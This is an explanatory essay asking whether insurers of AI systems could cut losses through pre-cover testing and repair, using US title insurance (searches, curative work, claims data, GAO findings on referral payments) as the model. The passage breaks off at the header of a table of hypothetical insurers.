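# Can AI insurers prevent losses the way title insurers do?

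## What does an insurer do, and what would it mean to prevent losses instead of paying for them?

A person or firm pays an insurer a set sum, the premium, and the insurer agrees to pay for specified losses if they occur. Few policyholders suffer a loss in any one year, so the insurer can use everyone's premiums to pay the claims of those who do. Most insurers spend most of their money on claims, but title insurers in the United States spend little of their income on them. Title insurers protect property buyers and their lenders against defects in ownership, such as a forged deed or an unpaid debt secured on the house, and they search the public records for such defects before they issue a policy.

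Insurers have begun to sell cover for harm done by artificial intelligence (AI) systems, and title insurance is a possible model for them. Could an AI insurer require testing and repair as a condition of cover, and would that reduce losses? The answer depends partly on how ordinary insurers make money.

### Where a premium dollar goes

An insurer first decides whether to cover a risk, on what terms and at what price, a process called underwriting. It collects the premium at the start and pays claims later, sometimes years later, so it sets part of the money aside as reserves and invests it in the meantime.

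The National Association of Insurance Commissioners (NAIC), the joint body of the US state regulators, adds up the accounts of the whole property and liability industry each year. According to the figures in NAIC's *U.S. Property & Casualty and Title Insurance Industries* (2026), about 58 cents of each premium dollar earned in 2025 went to claims and 9 cents to handling them, which includes investigators and defence lawyers. Another 26 cents went to running the business, including commissions, salaries and underwriting. That left 7 cents of underwriting profit, the best underwriting result in more than two decades, partly because no hurricane made landfall in the country. The industry lost money on underwriting in five of the ten years from 2016 to 2025, though only a little in two of them, and its investment earnings still gave it a net profit every year. At the end of 2025 it held $1.03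 trillion in reserves for claims it had not yet paid.

Two ratios summarize these accounts. The loss ratio is claims, usually including the cost of handling them, as a share of premiums. The expense ratio is operating costs, including any inspections the insurer pays for, as a share of premiums. Their sum is the combined ratio, and an insurer with a combined ratio above 100% is losing money before investment income. An insurer that collects $10 million in premiums and spends $6.5 million on claims and $2.6 million on operations has a loss ratio of 65%, an expense ratio of 26% and a combined ratio of 91%. Suppose it spends another $1 million on inspecting customers before it covers them. If claims then fall by $2 million, the loss ratio drops to 45%, the expense ratio rises to 36%, and the insurer is $1 million better off. If claims do not fall, the combined ratio rises to 101%, and the insurer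 loses $100,000 before investment income.

The real industry is close to the first case. In 2025, its loss ratio was 66.5% and its expense ratio was 25.8%. The expense ratio was 25.7% in the first half of 2026, according to NAIC's *Industry Snapshots* (2026). Title insurers reported a loss ratio of 4.4% and an expense ratio of 98.5%.

An insurance policy rarely covers a whole loss. The policyholder pays the first part, called the deductible, and the insurer pays the rest up to the policy limit. With a $25,000 deductible and a $1 million limit, a firm that suffers a $300,000 loss receives $275,000, and a firm that suffers a $3 million loss must pay at least $2 million itself. Policies also contain exclusions, which are clauses that remove some kinds of loss from coverage altogether. Most general liability policies, for instance, exclude harm that the policyholder intended. Insurers also buy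 reinsurance, which means they pay another company to take on part of their losses. They need it most where a single event could produce more claims than their capital can cover.

### One's own losses and other people's

A fire policy pays the owner of the building that burned. Insurers call this first-party cover. Liability insurance pays what the policyholder owes to somebody else, a third party, and the cost of fighting the case. This matters for prevention because, under liability insurance, the person who gets hurt is not the person who bought the policy. Parra and Winter (2023) note in *Optimal Insurance Contracts under Moral Hazard* that a company with few assets already has a kind of free insurance, since it cannot pay out more than it owns. Such a firm has less reason to buy liability cover or to be careful.

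Policies also differ in timing. An occurrence policy covers harm that happens during the policy period, no matter when the claim is made. Under a claims-made policy, as NAIC's *Glossary of Insurance Terms* defines it, both the event and the claim must fall within the term. Suppose a warehouse robot injures a visitor in November 2026 and the visitor sues in 2028. An occurrence policy for 2026 would cover the claim, but a claims-made policy for 2026 alone would not. In practice, many insurers also cover customers who renew for events going back to an agreed earlier date. The claims-made form is attractive to insurers when a technology changes every few months, because the insurer can reassess the system each year and does not remain liable for a version it last saw long ago.

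*Liability Insurance and Accident Prevention* (Abraham, 2005) traces early doubts in American law about whether liability insurance should exist. In 1873 the Supreme Court, considering contracts in which railways disclaimed responsibility for their own negligence, quoted a New York judge who blamed such contracts for "increasing accidents, through the decreasing care and vigilance" of the companies. Liability insurance drew the same complaint after it reached the United States from Britain in the 1880s. The courts upheld it anyway, having noticed that an insurer can charge a dangerous customer more than a safe one. According to Abraham, lawyers and reformers then largely neglected that insight for decades because they cared more about compensating the injured.

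### Carelessness and hidden risk

Economists call the judge's worry moral hazard: the weaker incentive to take care once someone else bears the loss. (The NAIC glossary treats it as a trait of personality, which is an older habit of the trade. The economists' version needs no bad character, only arithmetic.)

Suppose a retailer lets an AI agent, a program that carries out tasks by itself, pay its suppliers' invoices. Each year there is a 10% chance that the agent sends $200,000 to the wrong account. Having an employee check large payments would cost $5,000 a year and halve that chance. Without insurance, the check would save the retailer $10,000 a year on average, so it is worth the cost. If an insurance policy covers 80% of the loss, the check saves the retailer only $2,000, which is less than it costs. If the retailer therefore skips the check, misdirected payments are more likely and the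 insurer pays more in claims on average.

The standard remedy for moral hazard, which Parra and Winter trace to a 1963 paper by the economist Kenneth Arrow, is to leave part of the risk with the policyholder. In the retailer's case, a deductible would have to exceed $100,000 before the check was worth its cost to the retailer, and a deductible that large would leave the retailer with little insurance. The insurer can instead write the precaution into the contract. If it requires the check and takes $6,000 off the premium, the retailer comes out $3,000 ahead and the insurer $2,000 ahead. Parra and Winter observe that moral hazard would vanish if a contract could specify every precaution in every circumstance, but no contract can. A motor policy, for example, does not dictate how closely the driver watches the road. An AI policy could require a test before launch far more easily than it could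 require staff to stay alert six months later.

Adverse selection is a separate problem that arises before anyone signs. Higher-risk applicants tend to buy more cover when the insurer cannot tell them apart from the rest. Suppose half of all applicants have expected losses of $5,000 a year and half $15,000. An insurer that cannot distinguish them must charge about $10,000. The lower-risk half may decide that this is too much, and if they leave, the price has to rise to $15,000 for those who remain. Inspection addresses this problem directly because it reveals what the applicant knew and the insurer did not. It helps less with moral hazard, since the careless acts that matter may come after the inspection.

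Insurers have other tools too, and *Regulation by Liability Insurance* (Baker and Swedloff, 2013) lists seven: pricing by risk, underwriting, contract design, control over claims, loss prevention services, research and education, and dealings with public regulators. Its evidence on how insurers use them is mixed. For example, insurers that cover company directors against shareholder lawsuits did not require preventive steps as a condition of cover or give discounts for them. One veteran of that business recalled writing detailed safety recommendations for a client, who sent them back and did not want them in the files, presumably because a written list of known weaknesses could be used against the client in a lawsuit.

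Regulation by insurance is the idea that insurers' conditions, prices and inspections can reduce harm by more than insurance increases it by encouraging carelessness. In *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, Trout (2025) treats it as undisputed that this sometimes happens and asks how often, how strongly and under what conditions. Trout works for the Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a commercial interest in a favourable answer, but finds much less potential for small risks and for accidents with a firm's own products, where the market already punishes carelessness, than for catastrophes. A chatbot misleading a customer seems to be one of the small risks.

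### What could go wrong with an AI system

Discussions of AI insurance distinguish between the developer, which builds an AI model, and the deployer, which uses a system based on that model, as an airline does when it puts a chatbot on its website. One company can be both. When something goes wrong, the division of responsibility between them becomes contentious. techUK's *Understanding AI Insurance and the role it plays in AI Assurance* (2025) gives the example of a hiring algorithm that discriminates, where the employer that used it, the vendor that developed it and the suppliers of its training data might all share the blame.

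The losses a deployer faces are often mundane. Andrews, in *How AI liability risks are challenging the insurance landscape*, recounts that Air Canada had to honour a discount its chatbot had wrongly promised to a passenger. Other claims arise from leaked or intercepted data. The cyber insurer Coalition looked at nearly 200 claims from 2023 to 2025 and found chatbots cited in 5% of those about web privacy. These chatbot claims typically alleged that the chatbot's provider had captured conversations without the customer's consent. The retailer's misdirected payment would be a third kind of loss, and whether it falls under first-party or liability cover depends on whose money the agent sends away. A liability policy does not cover the loss of the retailer's own money, but it may cover the loss of a client's.

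Some losses involving AI are not caused by the victim's own systems. An employee of the engineering firm Arup paid millions to fraudsters who used deepfake videos of colleagues. Testing Arup's software would not have stopped the fraudsters from making the videos, but a rule that staff must call back before paying might have helped.

For a system the deployer controls, a pre-deployment evaluation is structured testing of the system and the controls around it before anyone relies on it. Testers might ask the airline's chatbot several thousand questions about fares and refunds, count the false answers, and then try to get it to reveal another passenger's booking. They might send the payment agent forged invoices and check whether a large transfer stops for human approval. Repair could mean narrowing what the system can access, correcting the documents it draws on, or adding the approval step,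 followed by another round of tests. AI assurance is the broader term for evidence from testing, audit or certification that a system is fit for a stated use.

techUK, a trade association for technology companies, describes a loop in which good assurance lowers premiums and insurers' demands in turn produce better assurance. It is a plausible account of how the market ought to work, but techUK offers no claims figures in support, and concedes that insurers lack the loss history to price such differences from experience. Practitioners sound less sure that the loop is running. Panos Leledakis, who heads a training company for financial advisers, told Andrews that insurers had begun to ask about AI policies, data access and staff training, but that he could not confirm this was yet a standard or decisive test for cover.

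### Three ways to pay for prevention

Insurance is prevention-centred when a main use of the premium is to find and remove causes of loss before cover begins, or when that work is a condition of getting cover. This definition doesn't specify who does the work or who pays for it, and both affect the incentives considerably.

An insurer can work to prevent losses itself. Pollution insurers, for example, send engineers to inspect how a landfill is built and how the waste goes into it, according to a Cato Institute article by Omri Ben-Shahar and Kyle Logue, two law professors who argue for regulation by insurance. An AI insurer that did the same would employ its own testers. It would have a strong reason to test thoroughly. Baker and Swedloff compare this to a bond, because an insurer that gives bad safety advice pays for the resulting loss, whereas a consultant pays only if somebody can prove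 negligence.

The insurer can also pay for prevention that others carry out, either by hiring an outside laboratory or by refunding part of the cost through a lower premium. Ben-Shahar and Logue mention car insurers that often take 20% off the premium for drivers who install an anti-theft tracking device. The insurer then needs less expertise of its own, but it still has to know which tests are worth buying.

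Finally, the insurer can require an evaluation and leave the applicant to arrange and pay for it. This option costs the insurer the least and is probably the easiest to start with. It also carries the greatest risk that the evaluation becomes a formality, because the applicant wants to pass and chooses the tester, who will not have to pay any claims.

If an insurer pays for a $20,000 evaluation on a policy with a $100,000 premium, its expense ratio on that policy rises by 20 percentage points. If the applicant pays, the same spending on prevention does not appear in the insurer's ratios. An AI insurer with an ordinary expense ratio could therefore be requiring a lot of testing or none.

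Under any of these arrangements, what an insurer can find in advance still depends on the kind of risk. *Unpacking Title Insurance*, by the actuaries Meade, Schubert and Randolph (2022), describes title insurance as covering past events. The cause of the loss already exists when the policy begins, and a searcher may find it in the records. Ordinary property and liability insurance covers future events. AI systems fall somewhere between the two. If a chatbot misstates the refund rules during a test, a tester can find the fault and an engineer can fix it. But the developer may later replace the underlying model, and a customer may then ask the chatbot a question that nobody thought to test.

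## How do title insurers turn premiums into search and repair?

A title insurer usually works through a title agent, a local firm that searches the records, arranges repairs, handles the sale money and issues the policy in the insurer's name. *Title Insurance* (2007), a six-state study by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO), reports that agents in other lines of insurance mainly sell, while title agents also search, examine and clear titles. NAIC figures show that agents issued about 94% of the 13.6 million title policies sold in 2025.

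### One house, three problems

Suppose a woman agrees to buy a house for $400,000 and borrows $320,000 of it. Her real estate agent or lender will probably choose the title agent, since few buyers know one. The title agent receives the signed contract, opens a file and takes charge of her deposit.

The agent then searches for every document that affects the property or the people selling and buying it, including deeds, mortgages, wills, divorce decrees, court judgments and tax records. County offices hold most of these. In some states agents use a title plant, a private database that copies the public records and indexes them by property. Staff at one highly automated plant told GAO that a search and examination typically took about 25 minutes. In New York, where plants were rare and searchers went from one county office to another, an insurer estimated that the whole process for a purchase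 took 90 to 120 days, including repairs to the title and a lawyer's review.

Those timings are nearly twenty years old, and software has improved since, but it is less clear how much a fast search overlooks. DataTrace, a company that sells title data, used AI to search only public records for 200 residential files. *AI Misses Key Title Matters in 40.8% of Files, DataTrace Study Finds* (2026), from the American Land Title Association (ALTA), the industry's trade body, reports that the search missed at least one meaningful matter in 40.8% of the files it could search. DataTrace has an interest in showing that public records are not enough.

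An examiner then puts the deeds in order to form the chain of title, in which each seller must have received the property from the previous owner. In this file the chain runs through a man who died in 2009. His son and daughter swore that they were his only heirs and sold the house to the present seller in 2010. The examiner also finds two mortgages. One is the seller's current loan. The other dates from 2010, and the seller says he repaid it years ago. But the records contain no release, the document in which a lender gives up its claim on the house. A search on the buyer's name also turns up a court judgment for $9,000 over an old business debt. As soon as she owns the house, the judgment will become a lien, a creditor's claim against the property.

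The agent now issues a preliminary commitment, a promise to insure on stated terms. It lists the requirements for issuing a policy and the exceptions the policy will not cover. Here the requirements include paying off the current loan and recording a release of the 2010 mortgage. The judgment against the buyer is an exception.

Curative work, the repair of defects before the policy is issued, starts from the requirements. The bank that made the 2010 loan has since merged with another, so the agent has to find the successor, prove that the seller repaid the loan, and persuade someone there to sign a release. This work is common and tedious. In a survey of 449 title professionals published by ALTA (2026), 59% named getting releases of earlier mortgages as the hardest part of curative work. Once the county records the release, the defect is gone for this buyer and every later owner. If the bank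 had vanished but the evidence of repayment was strong, the insurer might have covered the buyer despite the defect, which the trade calls insuring over it.

The judgment lien stays in place. In most states a loan used to buy a house ranks ahead of older judgments against the buyer, so the lender can tolerate the lien. If the creditor tries to collect by forcing a sale, the exception prevents the buyer, who knew about the debt and could have paid it, from passing the loss to the insurer.

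The dead man also had a third child, from an earlier relationship, whom the other two did not mention. No county record names her, and the examiner accepts the sworn statement. The insurer still bears the risk that she will claim a share. If she proves eight years later that she has a right to a third of the house, the insurer must pay the lawyers and then either buy out her share or compensate the owner, up to the policy's $400,000 limit.

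At the closing, the buyer signs, and her money and the lender's go into escrow, an account the agent holds for both sides. The agent pays off the seller's current mortgage, pays the seller the rest, and records the new deed and mortgage with the county. Two policies based on the same search then protect the owner up to the purchase price and the lender up to the loan amount.

### What makes this possible

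Title insurance creates little moral hazard among policyholders. An ordinary policy covers defects that already exist on the day of sale, such as a missing heir or an unreleased mortgage, which the new owner cannot cause through carelessness. GAO mentions a small number of policies that cover problems arising after closing.

A title insurer has good reason to search carefully before it issues a policy. The buyer pays the premium once, so an insurer that underestimates the risk cannot charge more the next year, as a motor insurer can. The lender's policy lasts until the borrower repays or refinances the loan, and the owner's policy lasts as long as she owns the house. Insurers don't know how many of their old policies are still in force because, as Insurance Journal (2008) reported, nobody has to tell them when an owner sells or a borrower refinances. For policies written in a given year,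 insurers have heard about only 11% of the eventual losses after twelve months, 57% after four years and 95% after fifteen, according to *Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses in the Land Title Insurance Industry* (2024), which the actuarial firm Milliman prepared for ALTA.

Demand for title insurance comes from mortgage lenders. A lender will not advance $320,000 against a house that someone else may own, and GAO notes that lenders also need a guarantee of ownership to sell the loan to investors on the secondary market. They therefore require a lender's policy as a condition of the mortgage. When the owner refinances, the new lender requires a new lender's policy, even though the owner's policy is still valid.

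Requiring borrowers to buy title insurance guarantees customers and also helps prevent losses. Because nearly every borrower has to buy it, the market doesn't attract mainly people with doubtful titles, so adverse selection is weak. The closing also gives the agent leverage it would not have over an owner already living in the house. The seller wants to be paid, the buyer wants to move in, and the lender holds back the money until the requirements are met. The seller's money then pays for much of the repair, because the agent settles the old mortgage, unpaid taxes and any lien against the seller out of the sale proceeds. The insurer or its agent finds the debts and arranges their payment, which costs far less than the debts themselves.

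Title insurers also need agents to be careful, because agents do the searches but insurers pay most of the claims. GAO found that contracts in California and Colorado made agents liable for up to the first $5,000 of a title claim, which insurers said encouraged more diligent searches. Elsewhere, agents often absorbed small claims informally. One insurer without such a deductible had recovered about $10 million from its agents by reviewing paid claims for their mistakes. Insurers also considered an agent's claims record when deciding whether to keep working with that agent.

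### How long the work takes

The most cited figures on this labour come from *More than pushing a button* (2024), a survey by the trade body ALTA and the consultancy ndp analytics. In 2023, an average standard file took 22 hours of work and an average difficult file took 45. Respondents classed 36% of their files as difficult, meaning the files needed substantial curative work.

The survey ran online in February and March 2024 and drew 674 responses from ALTA members and other title businesses. ALTA describes it as nationally representative but does not give a response rate, and firms with many troublesome files may have been more likely to respond. Respondents estimated their hours instead of logging them. A few very slow firms raise the averages. The median was 15 hours for a standard file and 30 for a difficult one, and three-quarters of firms reported 23 hours or less for a standard file.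 The averages also seem to weight all firms equally, regardless of how many closings they handle. Firms with more than 250 closings a month needed 19.4 hours for a standard file, though they classed a larger share of their files (44%) as difficult.

The 22 hours cover the whole transaction, from opening the file to issuing the policy. They include dealing with the lender, preparing documents, holding the signing and paying out the money, which a sale would require even if the title were perfect. Producing the title report took 3.3 hours and clearing the problems in it took 3.1, so search and repair, the work relevant to prevention, took 6.4 hours, or 29% of the total. In a difficult file, they take about 15 of the 45 hours. Some of the other work, such as chasing the lender about a lien, may also count as search or repair, but most of it is settlement.

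The 36% figure is also rough, because it averages each firm's own estimate and the survey set no common threshold for "substantial". Meade and colleagues put the share of title searches that reveal any defect at 25%, without giving a source. The two figures can't both be right if they measure the same thing, because files with serious defects cannot outnumber files with defects of any kind.

How often title insurers repair defects depends on what counts as a defect. The most common curative task in ALTA's 2024 survey was paying off loans, which 79% of firms did in more than a quarter of their files, followed by property taxes and homeowners' association dues. Paying off the seller's mortgage at closing protects the buyer from a real loss, but most sellers have a mortgage and know about it, so finding it doesn't require searching forty years of deeds. The 2026 survey is also ambiguous. ALTA's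 press release states that nearly 60% of *transactions* require clearing three to five title issues, while MBA NewsLink's *ALTA Study Highlights Complexity of Title Production*, a summary from the mortgage bankers' association, gives what appears to be the same figure as a share of *respondents*.

### Where the money goes

The average title policy in 2025 brought in $1,367 of premium and cost $53 in claims, including legal and other handling costs, according to NAIC. Agents received or kept 72.6% of the industry's operating expenses, or roughly $970 a policy. Another 16.1% went to the insurers' own staff.

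These proportions, which explain title insurers' 4.4% loss ratio, are nearly the reverse of those in other lines of insurance. Homeowners insurance is perhaps the fairest comparison because it covers the same houses. According to Milliman, both kinds of insurer spent nearly all of their premiums on claims and expenses from 2013 to 2022. Homeowners insurers spent 70% on claims and 27% on expenses, while title insurers spent a little over 4% on claims and 95% on expenses.

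Title insurers made a net profit of $1.3 billion in 2025, even though their combined ratio was 102.8%, the third year in a row above 100%. The ratio compares costs with premiums alone, but title insurers also have other operating income, such as fees for escrow and closing services. That income was about $1.4 billion, which turned an apparent operating loss into a gain of nearly $1 billion before investment income.

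There is no public figure for how much of the agents' share pays for search and repair. ALTA's 2024 study attributes about 70 cents of each dollar paid for title insurance and settlement to "upfront" research and repair. GAO found that agents received about 70% of premiums in 2005, but said this covered their commission as well as the search. GAO asked agents and insurers for cost data that would separate the two but did not receive it. This is one reason it has been hard to settle whether premiums are too high.

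### What the search misses

Milliman's *2025 Analysis of Claims and Claims-Related Losses* (2025), also prepared for ALTA, returns to the claims data to examine refinancing. It covers 161,934 purchase and refinance claims, about 80% of all claims reported on policies issued from 2014 to 2023. Fraud and forgery accounted for about 40% of the cost of refinance claims, compared with 20% for purchase claims. Refinance claims for fraud or forgery cost about $207,000 on average, including $68,000 for investigation and legal defence. Those from all other causes averaged about $30,000. These figures imply that only about one refinance claim in eleven involved fraud or forgery.

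The insurers supplied the data, and Milliman did not audit them. ALTA also had an interest in the result, since some people argue that refinancing hardly needs title insurance. Still, forgery plausibly hurts lenders most when no sale takes place, because a buyer will try to move in and soon meet the real owner, while a forged loan can go unnoticed for as long as somebody keeps up the payments.

Petrelli, president of the insurance rating firm Demotech, described one such case in a 2009 presentation to actuaries. A man lived near Washington in a house owned by his mother and sister, who were in Japan. He forged powers of attorney in their names and borrowed $40,000 against the house. The title agent accepted his explanation. When he stopped repaying the loan, the insurer, First American, paid the lender $40,000 and spent more than $17,000 on lawyers.

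A search of public records cannot detect a well-forged signature, but another of Petrelli's cases suggests that it can reveal some of the fraud that Milliman treats as impossible to find this way. A woman sold a house under the name of its owner, who had died twelve years earlier. The examiner found a probate file, the court record of a dead person's estate, in exactly the owner's name, but dismissed it as a coincidence. The officer handling the closing accepted a driver's licence in a different name because the seller said she had divorced. Neither told the other, and First American paid $150,000. An agent that compared the probate file with the mismatched licence would have stopped the sale.

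Other claims come from the agents' own work. In Milliman's 2024 study, faults in examining titles made up 12% of reported claims, faults in closing procedures 14%, and a category that includes errors in searching and in title plants 8%. These add up to about a third of claims, though some of the examination claims involved risks that nobody foresaw. Milliman also estimated that 29% of claim costs arose from matters a records search could not reveal, but that figure combines closing errors with fraud and forgery. A search can't reveal closing errors because they happen after the examiner reads the records, but a well-run office could prevent most of them.

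Some agents steal the money meant for clearing titles. Thomas Dameron, a Virginia lawyer whose company issued policies for First American, took money that buyers and lenders had given him to pay off old mortgages and put it into a shopping centre and a waste treatment plant. He kept up the monthly payments on the old loans so that nobody would notice. The scheme lasted seven months, until lenders sent out their January tax forms and several clients saw that they were still paying interest on mortgages they thought were gone. Twenty-four homeowners made claims, and First American paid about $2.6 million to clear their titles and nearly $500,000 more in legal and accounting costs. The old loans correspond to the seller's current mortgage in the example file, which the examiner found and the commitment required someone to pay off. Dameron's theft caused the loss even though the search had worked.

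### When house prices fell

The housing crash that began in 2007 exposed many such losses at once. *Title Insurance Loss Reserving* (Struzzieri, 2009) explains why. While prices were rising, an owner with a stray lien could sell or borrow enough to pay it off, and often nobody made a claim. When credit became scarce, owners could do neither. Lenders foreclosed on houses and ordered new title searches, which uncovered old defects, and lenders who were losing money had more reason to claim. Mortgage fraud was also rising. Agents who stole money could hide the thefts while new deposits kept arriving, but the thefts were discovered as business declined.

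*Title Insurance Loss Reserving* (Vaag, 2010) lists the industry's results by year. The last column shows how much of each year's loss ratio came from insurers raising their loss estimates for policies sold in earlier years.

| Year | Premiums and other income ($ billion) | Loss ratio | Points from older policies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2004 | 16.7 | 5.0% | 0.0 |
| 2005 | 18.3 | 7.8% | 1.9 |
| 2006 | 18.0 | 6.4% | 0.6 |
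| 2007 | 15.7 | 10.0% | 3.5 |
| 2008 | 11.2 | 12.8% | 5.5 |
| 2009 | 10.7 | 7.1% | 0.8 |

Part of the jump in losses as a share of income came from a fall in income, which dropped by more than a third between 2006 and 2008 because fewer people were buying or refinancing. The 2008 losses would have been about 8% of 2006 income. But losses also rose in dollars, from about $1.1 billion in 2006 to $1.4 billion in 2008.

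A loss ratio of 12.8% would be low for almost any other insurer, but it hurt title insurers because expenses already took up more than nine-tenths of premiums in ordinary years and they could not lay off searchers as fast as sales collapsed. The trouble continued after the loss ratio fell. The industry had an underwriting loss of about $210 million in 2010, according to ALTA's *A.M. Best Releases Report on Title Insurance Industry* (2011), which summarizes a credit rating firm's work. In 2011 title insurers paid $1.02 billion in claims on premiums of $9.47 billion, according to ALTA (2012). Cash payments lag behind the loss ratio because the ratio includes claims when insurers first expect them.

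Title insurers first expected claims on the policies they sold in 2006 to cost 5.8% of that year's income. By the end of 2009, they expected 7.9%. Agents had finished the title searches for those policies years before, and the insurers could not charge the buyers more premium.

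## Does the low loss ratio show that prevention works?

Even in 2008, title insurers spent less than 13% of their income on claims. The industry credits prevention, saying that agents find most defects and repair them before anyone suffers a loss. First American's *Title Insurance Protects the Critical Infrastructure that Underpins the U.S. Real Estate* (2026) announces a white paper with a section headed "Low Claims Are a Feature, Not a Bug". Critics, including several state regulators, think buyers overpay. They say claims look small because premiums are inflated, with much of the money going to agents and the people who send them customers. Both explanations could be partly right, and both predict a low loss ratio.

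### What GAO found

The 2007 GAO study was mainly about prices. GAO staff spent about a year studying California, Colorado, Illinois, Iowa, New York and Texas. They reviewed each state's laws, interviewed regulators, insurers and agents, and analysed financial data from NAIC, ALTA and two state regulators. They picked states that differed in size, customs, price regulation and the number of investigations into title companies, so the findings on misconduct may not represent the whole country.

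The industry did not supply the missing data on agents' costs. Insurers told GAO that they did not collect this data in a usable form and that their contracts generally let them audit only agents' escrow accounts and policy records. After the study came out, GAO staff explained it to more than 200 people in a telephone seminar. According to ALTA (2007), participants were concerned about the recommendations on agents providing data to state regulators.

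Five insurers held 92% of the national market in 2005, and the top five still held about 85% in early 2026. The 2026 figure comes from the company shares listed in HousingWire's *Title insurance premiums rise to $4.5B in Q1*, after adding together companies that belong to the same group. The Fidelity National group had about 30%, First American 26%, Old Republic 14% and Stewart 11%, and Westcor was the next largest.

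A market with few sellers can still have low prices if buyers shop around, but buyers of title insurance seldom do. Most people buy a house only a few times in their lives. Fidelity calculated that title insurance made up 4% of the closing costs, including the real estate agent's commission, on a $500,000 house in California, so buyers have little to gain from becoming experts. By the time the lender sends an estimate of title costs, somebody has usually chosen the title agent already.

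### Competing for referrals

Title agents compete instead for the real estate agents, lenders and builders who send them customers. Industry officials told GAO that this helps buyers, because a real estate agent whose clients have a bad closing will recommend someone else next time. This gives title agents a good reason to be quick and pleasant, but less clearly a reason to be thorough, since holding up a sale to look for a missing heir may annoy whoever referred the customer.

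Section 8 of the federal Real Estate Settlement Procedures Act (RESPA) bans giving or accepting anything of value for such referrals. A real estate firm may own part of a title agency, but it must disclose the connection, leave customers free to use another agency and accept nothing from the arrangement beyond a return on its ownership share. As of 2007, the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) enforced the ban and could seek injunctions but not fines.

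Investigators alleged that title agents had paid for real estate agents' trips, catering and business training. From 2003 to 2006, HUD and three of the six states closed 58 cases over referral fees, and the companies involved agreed or were told to pay about $101 million. The five biggest title insurers earned almost $2 billion in 2005 alone, and some regulators thought companies treated the penalties as a cost of doing business.

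Two-thirds of that money came from cases about reinsurance. In a settlement involving 26 states, regulators alleged that title insurers had bought reinsurance from companies set up with home builders, who sent the insurers customers in return. In a GAO example based on Colorado prices, a buyer pays $1,614 for an owner's and a lender's policy on a $250,000 house. The insurer keeps $350 for processing and gives half of the remaining $1,264, or $632, to the reinsurer, which accepts half the risk. At Colorado's loss ratio of 4.5%, the reinsurer can expect to pay about $36 in claims. The other $596, or 37% of what the buyer paid, is allegedly a reward for the referral. Regulators argued that insurers willing to give away so much of the premium were probably overcharging.

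Other referral payments went through sham title agencies, some of which had no office or employees. One licensed agent in Colorado owned all or part of 13 of them. The premium that such an agency keeps appears in the insurer's accounts as an operating expense, just as the cost of a search would.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) took over enforcement of RESPA from HUD in 2011. A presidential order described by the law firm Orrick (2026) directs the bureau to consider replacing the timing rules for mortgage cost disclosures with a materiality standard. The change could affect when buyers see title charges, which appear on those disclosures, but the order is mainly about access to mortgages.

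### What the agents' share pays for

In the five states where GAO could compare contracts, agents typically kept 80% to 90% of the premium on the policies they sold. Nationally, they received only 70% of all premiums, because insurers also sell some policies directly. Another 25% went to other expenses and 5% to claims.

If the agents' share of the premium mainly paid for searches, it should be smaller where buyers pay for the search separately. ALTA counted 30 states, plus the District of Columbia, where the regulated premium covers only the insurance and agents set their own search fee. But insurers told GAO that they gave agents about the same share of the premium in every state, and HUD officials said that the separate fee could be as large as the premium. Some agents may therefore be charging twice for the same search, although GAO had no reliable data on whether buyers in states with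 separate fees paid more in total.

Premiums also depend on house prices, though the work of searching a title mostly doesn't. GAO compared the cost of insuring a median-priced house in five cities in 2000 and 2005.

| City | Premium per $1,000 of cover | Median house price | Premium paid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dallas | −27% | +20% | −12% |
| Des Moines | 0% | +25% | +25% |
| Chicago | +2% | +66% | +69% |
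| New York | −3% | +98% | +93% |
| Los Angeles | −29% | +145% | +75% |

In Los Angeles, the insurer with the most business cut its rate by more than a quarter and still collected 75% more per house. Insurers and agents told GAO that title searches generally cost no more for expensive houses than for cheaper ones, and that the titles of cheaper houses often needed more repairs. They said that profits on expensive houses subsidized cheaper ones, but they had no data to show it. Only one of the six state regulators said the subsidy was intentional.

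The insurers' profits support the critics' case less than one might expect. The five largest title insurers earned a higher return on equity than the property and liability industry in all but one year from 1992 to 2005. The insurers replied that they needed the profits from good years to cover losses in bad ones, and the crash that followed gave some support to that argument. In 2025, according to NAIC, title insurers earned 22.2% on their capital, compared with 12.6% for property and liability insurers. But title insurers' profit was only about 6% of revenue, compared with 14% for property and liability insurers. Their return on capital is high largely because they hold so little capital. If buyers overpay, most of the excess probably goes to agents and to the cost of winning referrals. The insurers own some of those agents, so they may also profit that way.

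### Iowa charges for the search separately

Iowa prohibits the sale of title insurance. Lawyers and abstractors, who compile the records on a property, do the title work, and a state agency sells a guarantee based on it. In 2005, the state's guarantee for the lender cost $146 on a median-priced house in Des Moines, and the other required services cost about $550.

These prices show how much a loss ratio depends on what the premium includes. If claims averaged $35 a policy, they would be 24% of the price of the guarantee but only 5% of the total bill of about $700. A private insurer that included the search in its premium would therefore report a loss ratio of 5%, even if the search and the claims were the same.

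Iowa's example does not prove that a state guarantee saves buyers money. GAO cited a Bankrate survey in which Iowa's total closing costs were about the same as in five states where private insurers operate freely, including Nebraska and South Dakota. That comparison is crude because closing costs include lenders' fees. Private insurers also held about half of Iowa's market by selling policies from outside the state. The guarantee looks cheap partly because its price excludes the title search, which cost money in Iowa too.

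### The $600 billion estimate

The industry has tried to quantify the harm it prevents. First American's *Title Insurance Industry Mitigates Over $600 Billion in Estimated Risk Exposure Annually* (2024) presents an estimate by the company's chief economist, Mark Fleming. He put the exposure before curative work at $600 billion to $900 billion a year before the pandemic, and at more than $1 trillion during the sales and refinancing boom that followed. First American's *How Title Insurance Protects Property Rights and the U.S. Real Estate Economy* repeats the lower figure as "potential" claims exposure if curative work were eliminated.

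Exposure is different from loss. An owner could in principle lose a $400,000 house over a $3,000 tax lien, but can remove the danger by paying $3,000. The $600 billion estimate also can't plausibly be a measure of avoided losses. It comes to about $44,000 for each of the 13.6 million policies that insurers issued in 2025, while the average refinance claim that did not involve fraud or forgery cost about $30,000 in Milliman's data. Every policy, including those on houses with perfect titles, would have to produce a loss larger than that average claim.

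The comparison with no curative work at all is also unrealistic. If title insurers disappeared, lenders would still want to know who owned a house before lending against it, and buyers could hire lawyers to check, as they do in Iowa. Title insurers prevent only the difference between today's losses and the losses under the next best arrangement. That difference may be large, but it is certainly smaller than the losses if nobody checked.

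First American also calculates that premiums, adjusted for inflation and house prices, were 32% lower in 2024 than in 2016. This is evidence against the complaint that insurers take a growing share of a house's value. But the price of a search may not have fallen, because a premium can fall relative to the house's price while the buyer pays more for the same work, as happened in Los Angeles.

### One loss ratio, different amounts of prevention

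The loss ratio falls when the premium rises, even if losses stay the same. The table shows three imaginary title insurers, with dollar amounts per policy.

| Insurer | Claims without a search | Claims after the search | Premium | Loss ratio | Losses prevented |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
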